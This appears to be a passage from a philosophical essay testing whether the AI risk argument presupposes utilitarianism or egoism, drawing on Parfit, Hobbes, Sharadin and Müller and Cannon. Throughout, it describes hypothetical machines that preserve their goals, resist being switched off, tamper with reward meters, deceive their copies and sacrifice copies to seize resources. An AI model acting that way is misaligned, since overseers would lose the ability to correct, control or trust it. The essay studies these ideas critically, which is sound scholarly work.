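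Whether that answer works depends on what Nora wanted. The hypnotist is as good as a carpenter if she wanted never to fall short of her own goals, but not if she wanted there to be a boat. The paperclip maximizer's goal is of the second kind. It ranks possible futures by how many paperclips they contain, and a future in which it has happily lost interest in paperclips contains fewer. An agent that judges every plan by its present goal will therefore usually protect that goal, though there are exceptions. Gallow describes an agent that wants to press a certain button as often as possible, when each press changes what it wants. That agent should start pressing, even though doing so will change its goal.

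Southan and colleagues could still be right that some machines will care about achieving a goal only while they have it. Such machines would be easier to correct, but a machine whose goals might change next week can still use resources this week. Instrumental convergence would therefore still hold without goal preservation.

### An assumption about the machine

Critics can rightly object to the risk argument's assumption that an agent will maximize expected utility. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and adds that it leaves the agent's final goals completely open. The usual defence is that agents who choose in any other way can be led into guaranteed losses, so a process that makes agents more effective will eliminate them. Tarsney is sceptical of this defence. Nate Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs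 an account of what it is to promote a goal. The calculation with *w* shows that the argument also needs an agent whose other concerns are too weak to stop it, which maximization alone does not ensure.

A critic could add that AI risk theorists have imagined this kind of agent so often that they no longer notice how unusual it is. Few people are agents of this kind, and nobody knows how many machines will be.

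But assuming that a machine will behave this way does not mean approving of it. A locksmith sells shutters because he assumes that burglars will break a window if the door is locked. Someone who believes in absolute rights can also assume this about a machine, and will probably find it more frightening than a utilitarian would, because those rights would not constrain the machine.

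## Whose good the feared machine pursues

People sometimes reply that these arguments don't presuppose utilitarianism because the feared machine is closer to a rational egoist. A utilitarian gives everyone's welfare equal weight, whereas this machine would sacrifice all of us to its own goal. Omohundro similarly compares his chess robot to a sociopath.

The reply is right that the machine ignores other people's welfare, but "a goal of its own" can mean two things. The goal may be about the machine, such as its own reward or survival. Or it may be a goal that nobody else shares, such as a universe full of paperclips, no matter who makes them. Only a goal about the machine looks much like egoism.

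### Agent-neutral and agent-relative aims

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between moral theories. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. In one of his examples, someone who thinks that coercion makes the world worse might hold that we should all try to reduce it, whoever is doing it, which is an agent-neutral aim. Someone else might hold that each of us should refrain from coercing people, so that I mustn't coerce one person even to stop two others from doing it. My aim is then that *I* don't coerce anyone and yours is that *you* don't, so our aims differ although we accept the same rule.

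Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, had proposed a more formal test in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains it with a phone call. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. The principle behind my reason might apply to every person *p* and every act *A* in this form:

$$\text{If } A \text{ will make someone happy, then } p \text{ has reason to promote } A.$$

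In that case I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. But perhaps it matters that she is my friend, and the principle is

$$\text{If } A \text{ will make } p\text{'s friend happy, then } p \text{ has reason to promote } A.$$

The letter *p* now appears in the "if" part, so the reason refers back to the person who has it and is therefore agent-relative. By Nagel's test, utilitarianism is agent-neutral because its principle refers to welfare without specifying whose. Egoism's principle refers to *p*'s own welfare, so egoism is agent-relative.

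We can apply the same test to a machine's goals. The goal "that I make paperclips" refers to the machine that has it, while "that there be paperclips" doesn't. The two honest machines discussed earlier differ in the same way, since one has the goal of never lying itself and the other has the goal that nobody lies. But a machine with a neutral goal is only partly like a utilitarian. A utilitarian thinks that everyone has a reason to promote welfare, whereas a paperclip maximizer need not think that anybody else has a reason to make paperclips, or have any view about reasons at all.

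### What a rational egoist wants

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick defined egoism as each person taking his own greatest happiness as the ultimate end of his actions. Parfit's broader version, the Self-interest Theory, is that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his life go as well as possible for him. Happiness is only one account of what makes a life go well.

When the effects of an act are uncertain, the rational egoist chooses the greatest expected benefit to himself. In Parfit's example, an act has a nine in ten chance of bringing me a benefit *B*, and a one in ten chance of costing me twice as much. Its expected benefit is

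$$0.9 \times B - 0.1 \times 2B = 0.7B$$

Consequentialists do the same arithmetic with a different quantity. If I go west, I have a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and will otherwise save 20, so the expected number saved is 40. If I go east, I will save 30 for certain. A consequentialist who counts lives would tell me to go west. The egoist and the consequentialist both maximize an expected value, so we can't tell which of them a machine resembles from the fact that it does too.

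Rational egoism is a view about which acts are rational, and a machine can seek its own good without holding any such view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) uses "psychological egoism" for the descriptive claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. People who call the feared machine a rational egoist are predicting what it will want, so they presumably mean that it would act as rational egoism recommends.

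### One factory, three choices

Suppose a machine runs a small paperclip factory and has to decide what to do with it. It can do one of three things:

- **Keep it.** The machine makes 10 paperclips and earns a reward of 10, where reward is the number that reinforcement learning trains a machine to increase.
- **Hand it over.** A rival machine takes the factory, makes 12 paperclips, and dismantles the first machine for parts.
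- **Return the materials.** People use the metal for something they need, which adds 100 units of welfare, and they dismantle the machine.

Here is how four machines with different goals would score these choices, each by its own measure.

| Final goal | Keep | Hand over | Return | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| Paperclips that it makes itself | 10 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
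| As many paperclips as possible | 10 | 12 | 0 | Hand over |
| The greatest total welfare | 0 | 0 | 100 | Return |

Only the utilitarian machine returns the materials. If it enjoyed its reward, counting that pleasure would add a few units to the first column, and 100 would still be far larger. None of the other machines gives weight to what people would gain, so the reply is right about impartiality and welfare.

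The reply is much less precise about egoism. The paperclip maximizer gives up its existence for two extra paperclips, which is not how egoists behave. It values survival only as a means to its goal, so it has no reason to survive when its death serves that goal better. Parfit sets aside desires for mere means when he works out what would best fulfil a person's wishes. If I want to join a library only to meet a beautiful librarian, and you introduce me to her, none of my desires is left unfulfilled, although I still have no library card. Similarly, the rival that dismantles the paperclip maximizer and makes 12 paperclips leaves none of the maximizer's desires unfulfilled.

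In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore distinguished egoism as the view that "my own greatest happiness is the only good thing there is" from egoism "as a doctrine of means". A man who looks after himself so that he can do more for his country is at most an egoist about means, and the same is true of a paperclip maximizer that protects itself so that it can make more paperclips.

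*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a stranger example. A paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it, so it lets them see it change its own goals so that green paperclips will be terrible for it. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and the world contains more paperclips, which is what the maximizer wanted when it made the change. It has deliberately arranged for its future self to suffer a defeat, which no rational egoist would do.

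In practice, though, the paperclip maximizer will usually look like an egoist. It hands over the factory only if it trusts the rival. If there is a probability *r* that the rival will really make 12 paperclips, and otherwise it will make none, then handing over is worth 12*r*, and the machine does so only if

$$12r > 10, \quad \text{that is, if } r > 0.83$$

Few rivals will be both better than the machine at making paperclips and trustworthy enough to replace it. People who want to switch it off will generally not plan to make paperclips at all. So the prediction that it will resist being switched off is accurate in most of the cases we would worry about, even though the machine doesn't value its own life.

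The two machines that keep the factory also differ from each other. Suppose someone offers a fourth choice, in which the machine sets its own reward counter to 11 and makes no paperclips. The reward seeker accepts, and the machine that wants to be the one making paperclips refuses. It may be hard to know beforehand which of them one has built. Miller and colleagues discuss a machine that everybody thought had some goal in the outside world, until it found that it could tamper with the internal meter that recorded its progress. They think we should conclude that its goal was a high number on the meter all along. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists reward among the goals that training might give a future AI, since "try to get reinforced" is arguably the strategy that training strengthens most.

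### Can a goal be good for the machine?

Even the reward seeker may not be an egoist. Its goal refers to itself, but rational egoism concerns an agent's own good, and a higher reward number need not be good for the machine, just as a high odometer reading does not benefit a car. If reward is only a number the machine stores, its goal is agent-relative, like an egoist's, but achieving it does not make the machine better off.

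Whether the machines have a good to pursue depends on what makes a life go well, and Parfit considers several theories of this. On a hedonistic theory, a machine that feels nothing has no interests. On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. A machine might have a few of these goods, such as knowledge or rationality, but a pile of paperclips is probably not one of them.

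Desire-fulfilment theories better support the idea that the machine is an egoist. On the unrestricted version, it is directly in my interests for any of my desires to be fulfilled, even those about things that have nothing to do with me. If a machine can have interests in this way, 12 paperclips are better for the paperclip maximizer than 10, even if it isn't there to see them, so handing the factory to the rival is the selfish choice. A narrower version, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. On this version, the machine that wants to make paperclips itself gains something from keeping the factory, but the paperclip maximizer gains nothing from the rival's 12.

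Parfit's character Kate is a human counterpart to the machine that wants to make its own paperclips. She is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and she works so hard that she becomes exhausted and depressed. Because she is a hedonist about self-interest, she thinks she is acting against her own interests. On a desire-fulfilment theory, she may be doing what is best for herself, because the books get better.

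Parfit warns against defining a person's good as whatever she most wants, which would make every one of these agents an egoist. Some writers say that an act that best fulfils someone's present desires by definition maximizes her utility, and conclude that everyone always pursues her own interests. He thinks this makes egoism trivially true, and says that such a definition isn't about self-interest on any plausible theory of it. In one of his examples, he chooses a painful death to save several other people, knowing that the rest of his life would have been well worth living. That choice would be selfish if the definition were right.

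Writers on AI can make this slip without meaning to defend egoism. Miller and colleagues say that it will not be in an AI's "self-interest" to carry out a costly threat once the threat has failed. They mean that carrying it out would lower the AI's score by its own utility function, and that would be just as true of a machine whose utility function measured human happiness.

Brink (2012), in *Sidgwick and the rationale for rational egoism*, suggests classifying theories of rationality by whose welfare they treat as mattering. On person-neutral theories, it makes no rational difference who receives a benefit or a harm, while rational egoists hold that what matters is the benefit to oneself. The paperclip maximizer is hard to place in this classification because it isn't concerned with anyone's welfare.

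### The paperclip maximizer as a total utilitarian

Joe Carlsmith, whose six premises Thorstad's version of the risk argument follows, objects to drawing the contrast with utilitarianism too sharply. In an essay about being "nicer than Clippy", a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, Carlsmith writes that this machine "looks a lot like" a total utilitarian. Its only aim is to cover the universe with one kind of thing in its most efficient form. A hedonistic utilitarian with enough power would apparently fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Our bodies are not an efficient way to produce pleasure, so this would mean eliminating us.

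Suppose the utilitarian machine in the factory example could turn people and materials together into hedonium, for a net gain of 1,000 units of welfare. If total pleasure is all that counts and its estimate is right, it will prefer this to the 100 units from returning the materials. For the people involved, the result is about the same as with paperclips.

Carlsmith is right about the resemblance, which comes partly from agent-neutrality. Both goals are about the world as a whole, so nobody's house or garden is outside their scope. Carlsmith contrasts this with liberal societies, where people generally tolerate one another's odd hobbies. An egoist cares how you furnish your house only if it affects him. Carlsmith says the utility functions in these discussions needn't rank how good the whole world is, but often end up looking as if they do.

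This is a strong objection to the egoist reply, because the paperclip maximizer has the form of a neutral moral theory, not egoism. It is weaker as evidence that the risk argument presupposes utilitarianism. Carlsmith himself notes that the worry applies in principle to goals that don't fit the pattern, such as curing cancer. The reward seeker in the table doesn't fit the pattern either, and it would resist being switched off at least as strongly as the paperclip maximizer.

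### Reasons that come from present desires

The Present-aim Theory, which Parfit sets against the Self-interest Theory, may be a better fit than egoism. In its simplest form, the Instrumental version, each of us has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our present desires, among which Parfit counts intentions, projects and other aims. These desires need not concern one's own welfare. Parfit quotes Hume, who thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

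On this version, all four machines choose correctly, since each does what best fulfils its desires. For the reward seeker, following its present aim may be the same as following its self-interest. The two theories coincide if someone's only present aim is that his own life go as well as possible, as a review of Parfit's book in The New York Review of Books points out. The reward seeker meets this condition if reward is good for it and it now wants the greatest reward over its whole existence.

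The theories have different implications when an agent's desires change. On the Self-interest Theory, combined with a desire-fulfilment account of what is good for an agent, the agent should try to fulfil the desires it will have throughout its life, including ones it hasn't acquired yet. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips, but tomorrow its owners will replace that goal with making staples. It has a coil of wire that would make 10 paperclips today or 15 staples tomorrow. If it cares about fulfilling its desires whenever it has them, and a staple will fulfil the new desire as much as a paperclip fulfils the old one, it will save the wire. If it acts only on what it wants now, it will make paperclips today, and will stop the owners from changing its goal if it can.

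The machine in the risk argument judges the future by its present desires. An egoist might even welcome a change in its desires, if the new ones were easier to satisfy and it would be more content with them.

Parfit, following a hint in Sidgwick, thinks the self-interest theorist occupies an awkward middle position. Utilitarians ask me to be neutral between people and between times, and present-aim theorists ask for neither. The self-interest theorist asks me to be neutral between times but not between people.

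| | Must I be neutral between people? | Must I be neutral between times? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest theorist | No | Yes |
| Present-aim theorist | No | No |

Sidgwick thought that if the egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, we can ask him why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Parfit argues that any defence the egoist gives for favouring himself will also defend favouring the present.

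The paperclip maximizer is an odd mixture by these standards. Its goal is neutral between people and between times, because a paperclip counts the same whoever makes it and whenever. But the machine pursues paperclips because that is the goal it has now. If its goal had been to make staples, it would have pursued that just as single-mindedly.

Someone could object that Parfit rejects the Instrumental version. He prefers a Critical version, on which some desires, such as a desire for something that is in no respect worth desiring, are irrational and give us no reason to act. He is fairly generous about odd desires, and calls a man's wish for parsley on the moon, an example from Nagel, "an excellent whim". But a desire for paperclips with no paper to hold and nobody to use them seems harder to defend, so perhaps the machine has no good reason to make them.

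The risk argument is compatible with this, just as it is compatible with the madman having no good reason to press his nuclear button. Parfit himself distinguishes the reason that explains why someone acted from a good reason for acting, and the risk argument requires only the first kind. So the Instrumental version describes the machine well, but someone who fears the machine can still reject that version as an account of what is worth doing.

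This also lets the argument avoid a dispute about egoism. Sidgwick thought an egoist could escape the case for utilitarianism by declining to say that his happiness was part of the universal good, and claiming only that it was the ultimate rational end *for himself*. Moore called the idea that egoism is rational absurd, and complained that Sidgwick never defined "for himself". A paperclip maximizer doesn't have to make any such claim, because it can pursue paperclips without believing that they are good, either for itself or for anyone else.

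### How copies would treat one another

Copying an agent shows whether its goal refers to itself. Computer programs are easy to copy, so this may well happen with AI. If we copy a machine whose goal is that there be paperclips, the copy has the same goal. If we copy a machine whose goal is "that I get reward", the original's goal is that the original get reward, and the copy's goal is that the copy get reward. This is Parfit's contrast between common aims and different aims.

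Suppose that two copies each own a tool. Each copy can make 10 paperclips with its own tool or 12 with the other's. They decide separately whether to lend their tools or keep them, and each earns one unit of reward for every paperclip it makes itself. The table shows the results for one of the copies.

| | The other lends | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Its own paperclips if it keeps | 22 | 10 |
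| Its own paperclips if it lends | 12 | 0 |
| Total paperclips if it keeps | 22 | 20 |
| Total paperclips if it lends | 24 | 22 |

A reward seeker makes 10 more paperclips by keeping its tool, whatever the other does. So both keep their tools, and each ends up with 10 paperclips when it could have had 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both do worse as a result. Paperclip maximizers compare totals instead, and lending a tool raises the total by 2 whatever the other does, so both lend without needing a contract.

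If a reward seeker is sure that an exact copy of itself will choose as it does, it may reason that the only possible results are 10 each and 12 each, and lend its tool after all. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It works only for copies that think very much alike, and a reward seeker would still deceive its copy if it could.

Two utilitarian machines would also lend each other their tools if making paperclips benefited anyone. So a paperclip maximizer behaves like a utilitarian toward its copies, while a reward seeker behaves like an egoist. This difference could matter to people trying to control such machines, because they could reward one reward seeker for reporting on another, but paperclip maximizers would report on each other only if they expected this to produce more paperclips.

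Machines with neutral goals can still conflict when their goals differ. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer will compete for the same metal even though neither has a selfish goal. Miller and colleagues imagine the two forming an alliance, in which each changes its utility function to give half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a more powerful machine whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because by their new goals the thumbtacks that three machines could make at peace outweigh the loss of paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer has now agreed to a world without paperclips through two changes that each made sense by its goals at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made the first change only with a safeguard against later changes that would be worse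 by its original goal.

### Hobbes on the desire for power

Thomas Hobbes gave a version of the reasoning about power in *Leviathan* in 1651, more than a century before Bentham, which suggests that it didn't come from utilitarianism. Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good. That good may be anything the man wants, so power by definition helps with nearly every goal.

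Hobbes went on to attribute to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only in death. He explained that people may seek more power even when they don't hope for greater pleasures and would be content with a moderate amount, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have. Kings, who have the most power, therefore work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. On this reasoning, a farmer who wants only to keep his one field might need to control the hill above it, and then the road to the hill. Bostrom's machine whose goal is just 32 paperclips has a similar difficulty, because it can always do a little more to make sure of them.

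Hobbes's premises were not utilitarian. He thought that people use the word "good" for whatever they desire, and that nothing in the objects themselves gives us a common rule of good and evil. His argument includes no sum of everyone's welfare and no duty to increase it. If it belongs to any ethical tradition, it is the egoist one. Sidgwick says that people "not improperly" call the basis of Hobbes's morality egoistic, and Moore says that Hobbes's ethics rests on the doctrine that one's own happiness is the only good.

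But the reasoning about power doesn't depend on egoism either. A woman who cares only that her children have enough to eat has the same reason as a selfish man to worry about next year's harvest and about thieves. Hobbes has to assume that people want something in the future and that others may take away their means of getting it.

Hobbes's argument is narrower than Bostrom's in one respect, since it depends on the danger from other people. A paperclip maximizer alone in the universe would still have reason to acquire more matter and energy. Hobbes's remedy also fits the machine less well. He thought that people are equal enough for the weakest to be able to kill the strongest, by a trick or by joining with others, so everyone has reason to accept a common ruler and live in peace. A machine far stronger than all of us would have much less reason to accept one.

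Hobbes's remedy also relies on fear of death. A reward seeker has something like that fear, because it gets no more reward once someone switches it off, so the threat of being switched off might restrain it as long as people could carry out the threat. But a paperclip maximizer with a thousand copies would lose very little if we destroyed one, and it would accept that loss if the distraction let the other copies take over a steelworks.

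## Is reason as maximization a utilitarian idea?

Hobbes's kings, the paperclip maximizer and the reward seeker each start with a different goal and look for the surest way to achieve it. A critic who grants that none of them cares about the general welfare can still object to this way of reasoning. On this version of the charge, the risk argument treats intelligence as the efficient pursuit of a fixed end, an idea that came from utilitarianism by way of economics. Loi and colleagues' complaint about "a narrow view of human reason" suggests this objection, as does Crary's view that real agents can step back from their impulses.

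### The optimizing mindset

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) describes an "optimizing mindset" common among computer scientists and economists. He says it has led to an approach to AI ethics that aims to fulfil human preferences as far as possible. He calls this approach "preference-based utilitarianism", thinks it faces serious objections, and proposes a "humanistic" ethics instead. According to an essay on the Nuffield Foundation's website, it is unsurprising that Stuart Russell is drawn to a utilitarianism of preferences, because AI scientists put "great emphasis on optimisation as the core operation of rationality".

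In both accounts, ideas about optimizing shape ethics. Someone who thinks that being rational means optimizing may conclude that being good does too, and then needs something to optimize, which utilitarianism provides. Some engineers may well have become utilitarians this way, but their ethics would then come from their idea of reason, and the critic's argument requires the reverse.

Russell holds both views, but they can be separated. He warns that a machine with a fixed, badly specified objective will pursue it at our expense, and he argues that engineers should stop building machines with fixed objectives. He uses utilitarian ideas when he asks what a machine should do for many people whose preferences conflict. Someone who thought he was quite wrong about that could still accept the warning.

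### Chiang's devil

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the maximizer is a portrait of capitalism. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the whole earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says this machine grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology startup wishes it could. It also lacks what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Nearly every adult has done this at some time, yet a machine clever enough to conquer the world never does. He argues that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

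Chiang thinks the fears people have about such machines are probably genuine. He argues that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", and that the fears reflect "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue".

The machine Chiang describes is not a utilitarian. A company that works only for its shareholders ignores its workers, its customers and the people downstream of its factories, all of whom a utilitarian would count. Chiang traces the machine's attitude to the libertarianism of Ayn Rand, a novelist who defended selfishness and attacked altruism.

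Chiang (2023) relies on something very like instrumental convergence in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, where he writes that capitalism will "do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off". If that is right, an organization with an open-ended goal resists interference even though few of the people in it want power for its own sake. Unlike the people who fear AI, Chiang thinks the maximizer we should worry about is the corporation, perhaps with AI to help it. He calls the corporation a maximizer in order to condemn it, so he can hardly think that calling something a maximizer recommends maximizing.

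Chiang's essay explains why the story might appeal to people in the technology industry, but a danger can be real even if it resembles the people who warn about it. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) answers Chiang with a parallel. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody infers that stars are the real fusion plants and that we'll never build any others.

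In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She calls talk of superhuman AI, whether excited or terrified, the refrain of "a fast-growing, dangerous and powerful ideology", and says in her subtitle that it erases what is most important about being human. This is a good objection to the view that a machine that plans better than we do is therefore better than we are. Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't imply that view, because it covers one ability, which need not be the one that matters most.

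### Means and ends before Bentham

The idea that reason finds the means to our ends is much older than utilitarianism. Aristotle wrote that a doctor takes healing as his end and deliberates only about how to bring it about. Kant, whose ethics is not utilitarian, held that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power, so far as they are rational. He thought morality was a different matter, but he didn't doubt that people reason in this way.

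Kant used a convergence argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* lists him among several philosophers who drew conclusions about what everyone has reason to do without asking what each person wants. On a common reading, Kant argued that beings with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls, who offered his theory of justice as an alternative to utilitarianism, relied on "primary goods", which people have reason to want whatever their idea of a good life. These include opportunities, income and wealth, and are similar to the goods on Bostrom's list. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, argued that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity to have goals.

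Sharadin suggests that these philosophers reached hopeful conclusions and Bostrom an alarming one because they were considering different kinds of agents. Kant's reason to want a helpful world applies to people because we need one another. It is much less reassuring about a machine that can manage by itself.

A critic could fairly reply that finding means to an end is different from maximizing. Aristotle's doctor wants to cure his patient, and he stops once he has. The practice of assigning numbers to outcomes also reached AI through economics, where Bentham's influence was strong. But expected utility is older than Bentham, who was born in 1748. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that gave him an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket was worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the man might be wise to sell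 it for 9,000, because the certain money would be worth more to him than the gamble. Bernoulli was advising the man about his own money and didn't ask what would be best for everybody.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin also examines the connection between goals and reasons. On the view he calls promotionalism about instrumental reasons, you have an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of your goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up your umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Bostrom's argument then goes as follows:

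1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal.
3. So almost every superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them.

Sharadin accepts the connection between goals and reasons but disputes the claim that extreme resources promote almost any goal. On an obvious account, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose the baseline is the probability if the agent does nothing. If an applicant will get a job provided he does nothing, then doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't raise his chances above that baseline.

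Comparing the probability before and after the act has its own problem. Suppose an academic, Artie, has a 0.88 chance of deciding to publish regularly, a 0.1 chance of deciding to publish now and then, and a 0.02 chance of deciding to publish nothing. His chances of tenure on these plans are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001. Before he decides, his chance of tenure is

$$0.88 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.02 \times 0.001 \approx 0.911$$

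If he now decides to publish occasionally, his chance of getting tenure drops to 0.75. By this test, publishing occasionally works against tenure, although it is much better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only relative to some alternative act. Publishing now and then promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons are relative to alternatives in the same way, which makes some claims about them less alarming than they sound. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. But this isn't a reason to eat people rather than ordinary food, so it is worrying only if he is short of other things to eat.

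Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources rather than none, but that reason is dangerous only if those are the machine's only options. A reason to acquire extreme levels rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. If you want a stick of gum, a dollar is as good as a million. Sharadin suggests, half seriously, that we could guarantee every agent a basic income. Even for an open-ended goal like calculating the digits of pi, where *having* more resources helps, *trying* to get an extreme amount is harder and may fail disastrously.

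Sharadin considers another account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like what the goal describes. On this account, if your goal is to count every grain of sand, counting one more promotes it, but owning a power station doesn't. This blocks Bostrom's argument, but it also implies that buying a plane ticket doesn't promote your goal of being in Rome. He acknowledges that the account's defenders usually combine it with some account based on probability.

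The result about comparisons seems right, and the earlier calculation of when an agent would seize power has this form. So Sharadin has a good case against the claim that almost any goal makes a machine dangerous. The case is weaker against the claim that an open-ended goal makes a machine dangerous when the machine is likely to succeed.

He also thinks that any reasons of this kind that exist are probably very weak. If so, most agents shouldn't worry us, since few people would go to much trouble for a one in a billion improvement in their chances of buying gum. But a maximizer acts on even the weakest reason if nothing counts against it, which is why Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. So the argument here depends on maximization, and a critic who doubts that machines will maximize can resist it.

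If promotionalism is false, that might be because some instrumental reasons don't come from promoting goals. This would not affect Bostrom's argument, which requires only that agents have some reason to do whatever promotes their goals. Or it might be false because agents have no reason to promote worthless goals. The paperclip maximizer would then have no reason to seek resources, but it would seek them anyway, like the madman who presses his nuclear button.

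### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) turn the worry about narrow reason into an objection to the logic of the standard argument. They reduce that argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, the premises seem to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

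Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through is invalid.

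We could try to repair the argument by taking "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. But people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand might one day wonder why he was doing it, and we would expect a much better thinker to be able to wonder too. Alternatively, we could take "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence throughout. Go programs already have superhuman skill of this kind, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything outside the game. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it looks beyond the board and notices the off switch. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can notice so much would fail to notice that its goal is worth questioning.

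Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a list of thoughts that an improved Go program might have. Defenders of the argument suppose that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but could not think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

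The last item on their list of thoughts the Go program can't have is that "maximal overall utility is better than minimal overall utility", which is close to a utilitarian slogan. The conception of reason they criticize leaves out this idea along with honour, rights and promises.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He points out that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in two senses. The machine may be able to consider it, or it may also be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine can consider any thought we can, but its intelligence stops it from concluding that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has no negative utility as long as the number of wins stays the same. If it means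 violations of the Ten Commandments, or a loss of pleasure, the machine can conclude that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström expects it to answer, roughly, "Yes, but so what?"

To choose between goals, a machine needs a standard, and the paperclip maximizer's only standard is the number of paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a machine couldn't find a more fundamental measure of value and adopt a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

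Müller and Cannon's own example supports Häggström here. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who carries out his orders as well as he can, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This is broader thinking than the soldier's, but she is still looking for the best means to victory, and nothing in the example requires her to ask whether her side should win. Similarly, a machine might think broadly enough about means to notice its off switch without taking the further step of questioning its final goal.

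Häggström also claims that all intelligence is instrumental, and the critics have a stronger case against this claim. He suggests that we may reconsider our goals because we are confused about what we want, and says that a heroin addict who robs his mother is one of the closest human likenesses to the maximizer's dedication. Most people would say that the addict's reason is impaired. But we can reject Häggström's theory of reason and still fear the machine. The risk argument requires a machine that can plan across the whole world and won't revise its goal, and such a machine would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent.

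Häggström names one possibility that would defeat the argument, the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It combines three claims, that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. If all this is true, a clever enough paperclip maximizer would reform. Häggström doubts it but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the risk would be 40 percent if the Tall Order were false and nothing if it were true, and that we give it a one in four chance of being true (the figures are only for illustration). The risk is then

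$$0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.3$$

so the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Nor is it clear that a reformed machine would be safe. If the moral truth turned out to be hedonistic utilitarianism, the machine might turn us into hedonium.

There are possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, with suggesting that we think of a machine's goal as changing while the machine reflects, until it settles. On the orthogonality thesis it could settle on almost any goal, and on the Tall Order it could settle on only one. If there are a few goals it could settle on, engineers would need to start the machine near a good one.

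### What trained agents have done

Language models readily produce the moral thoughts that Müller and Cannon rule out in their list. GPT-4o gave Thorstad a moral reason for refusing to give people tumours for cancer research, which was that doing so would cause unnecessary harm. When he asked whether it would hoard keys in a game and leave the chests shut, it gave the instrumental reason that this would be inefficient, given the object of the game. Thorstad thinks that systems with this much understanding are much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal.

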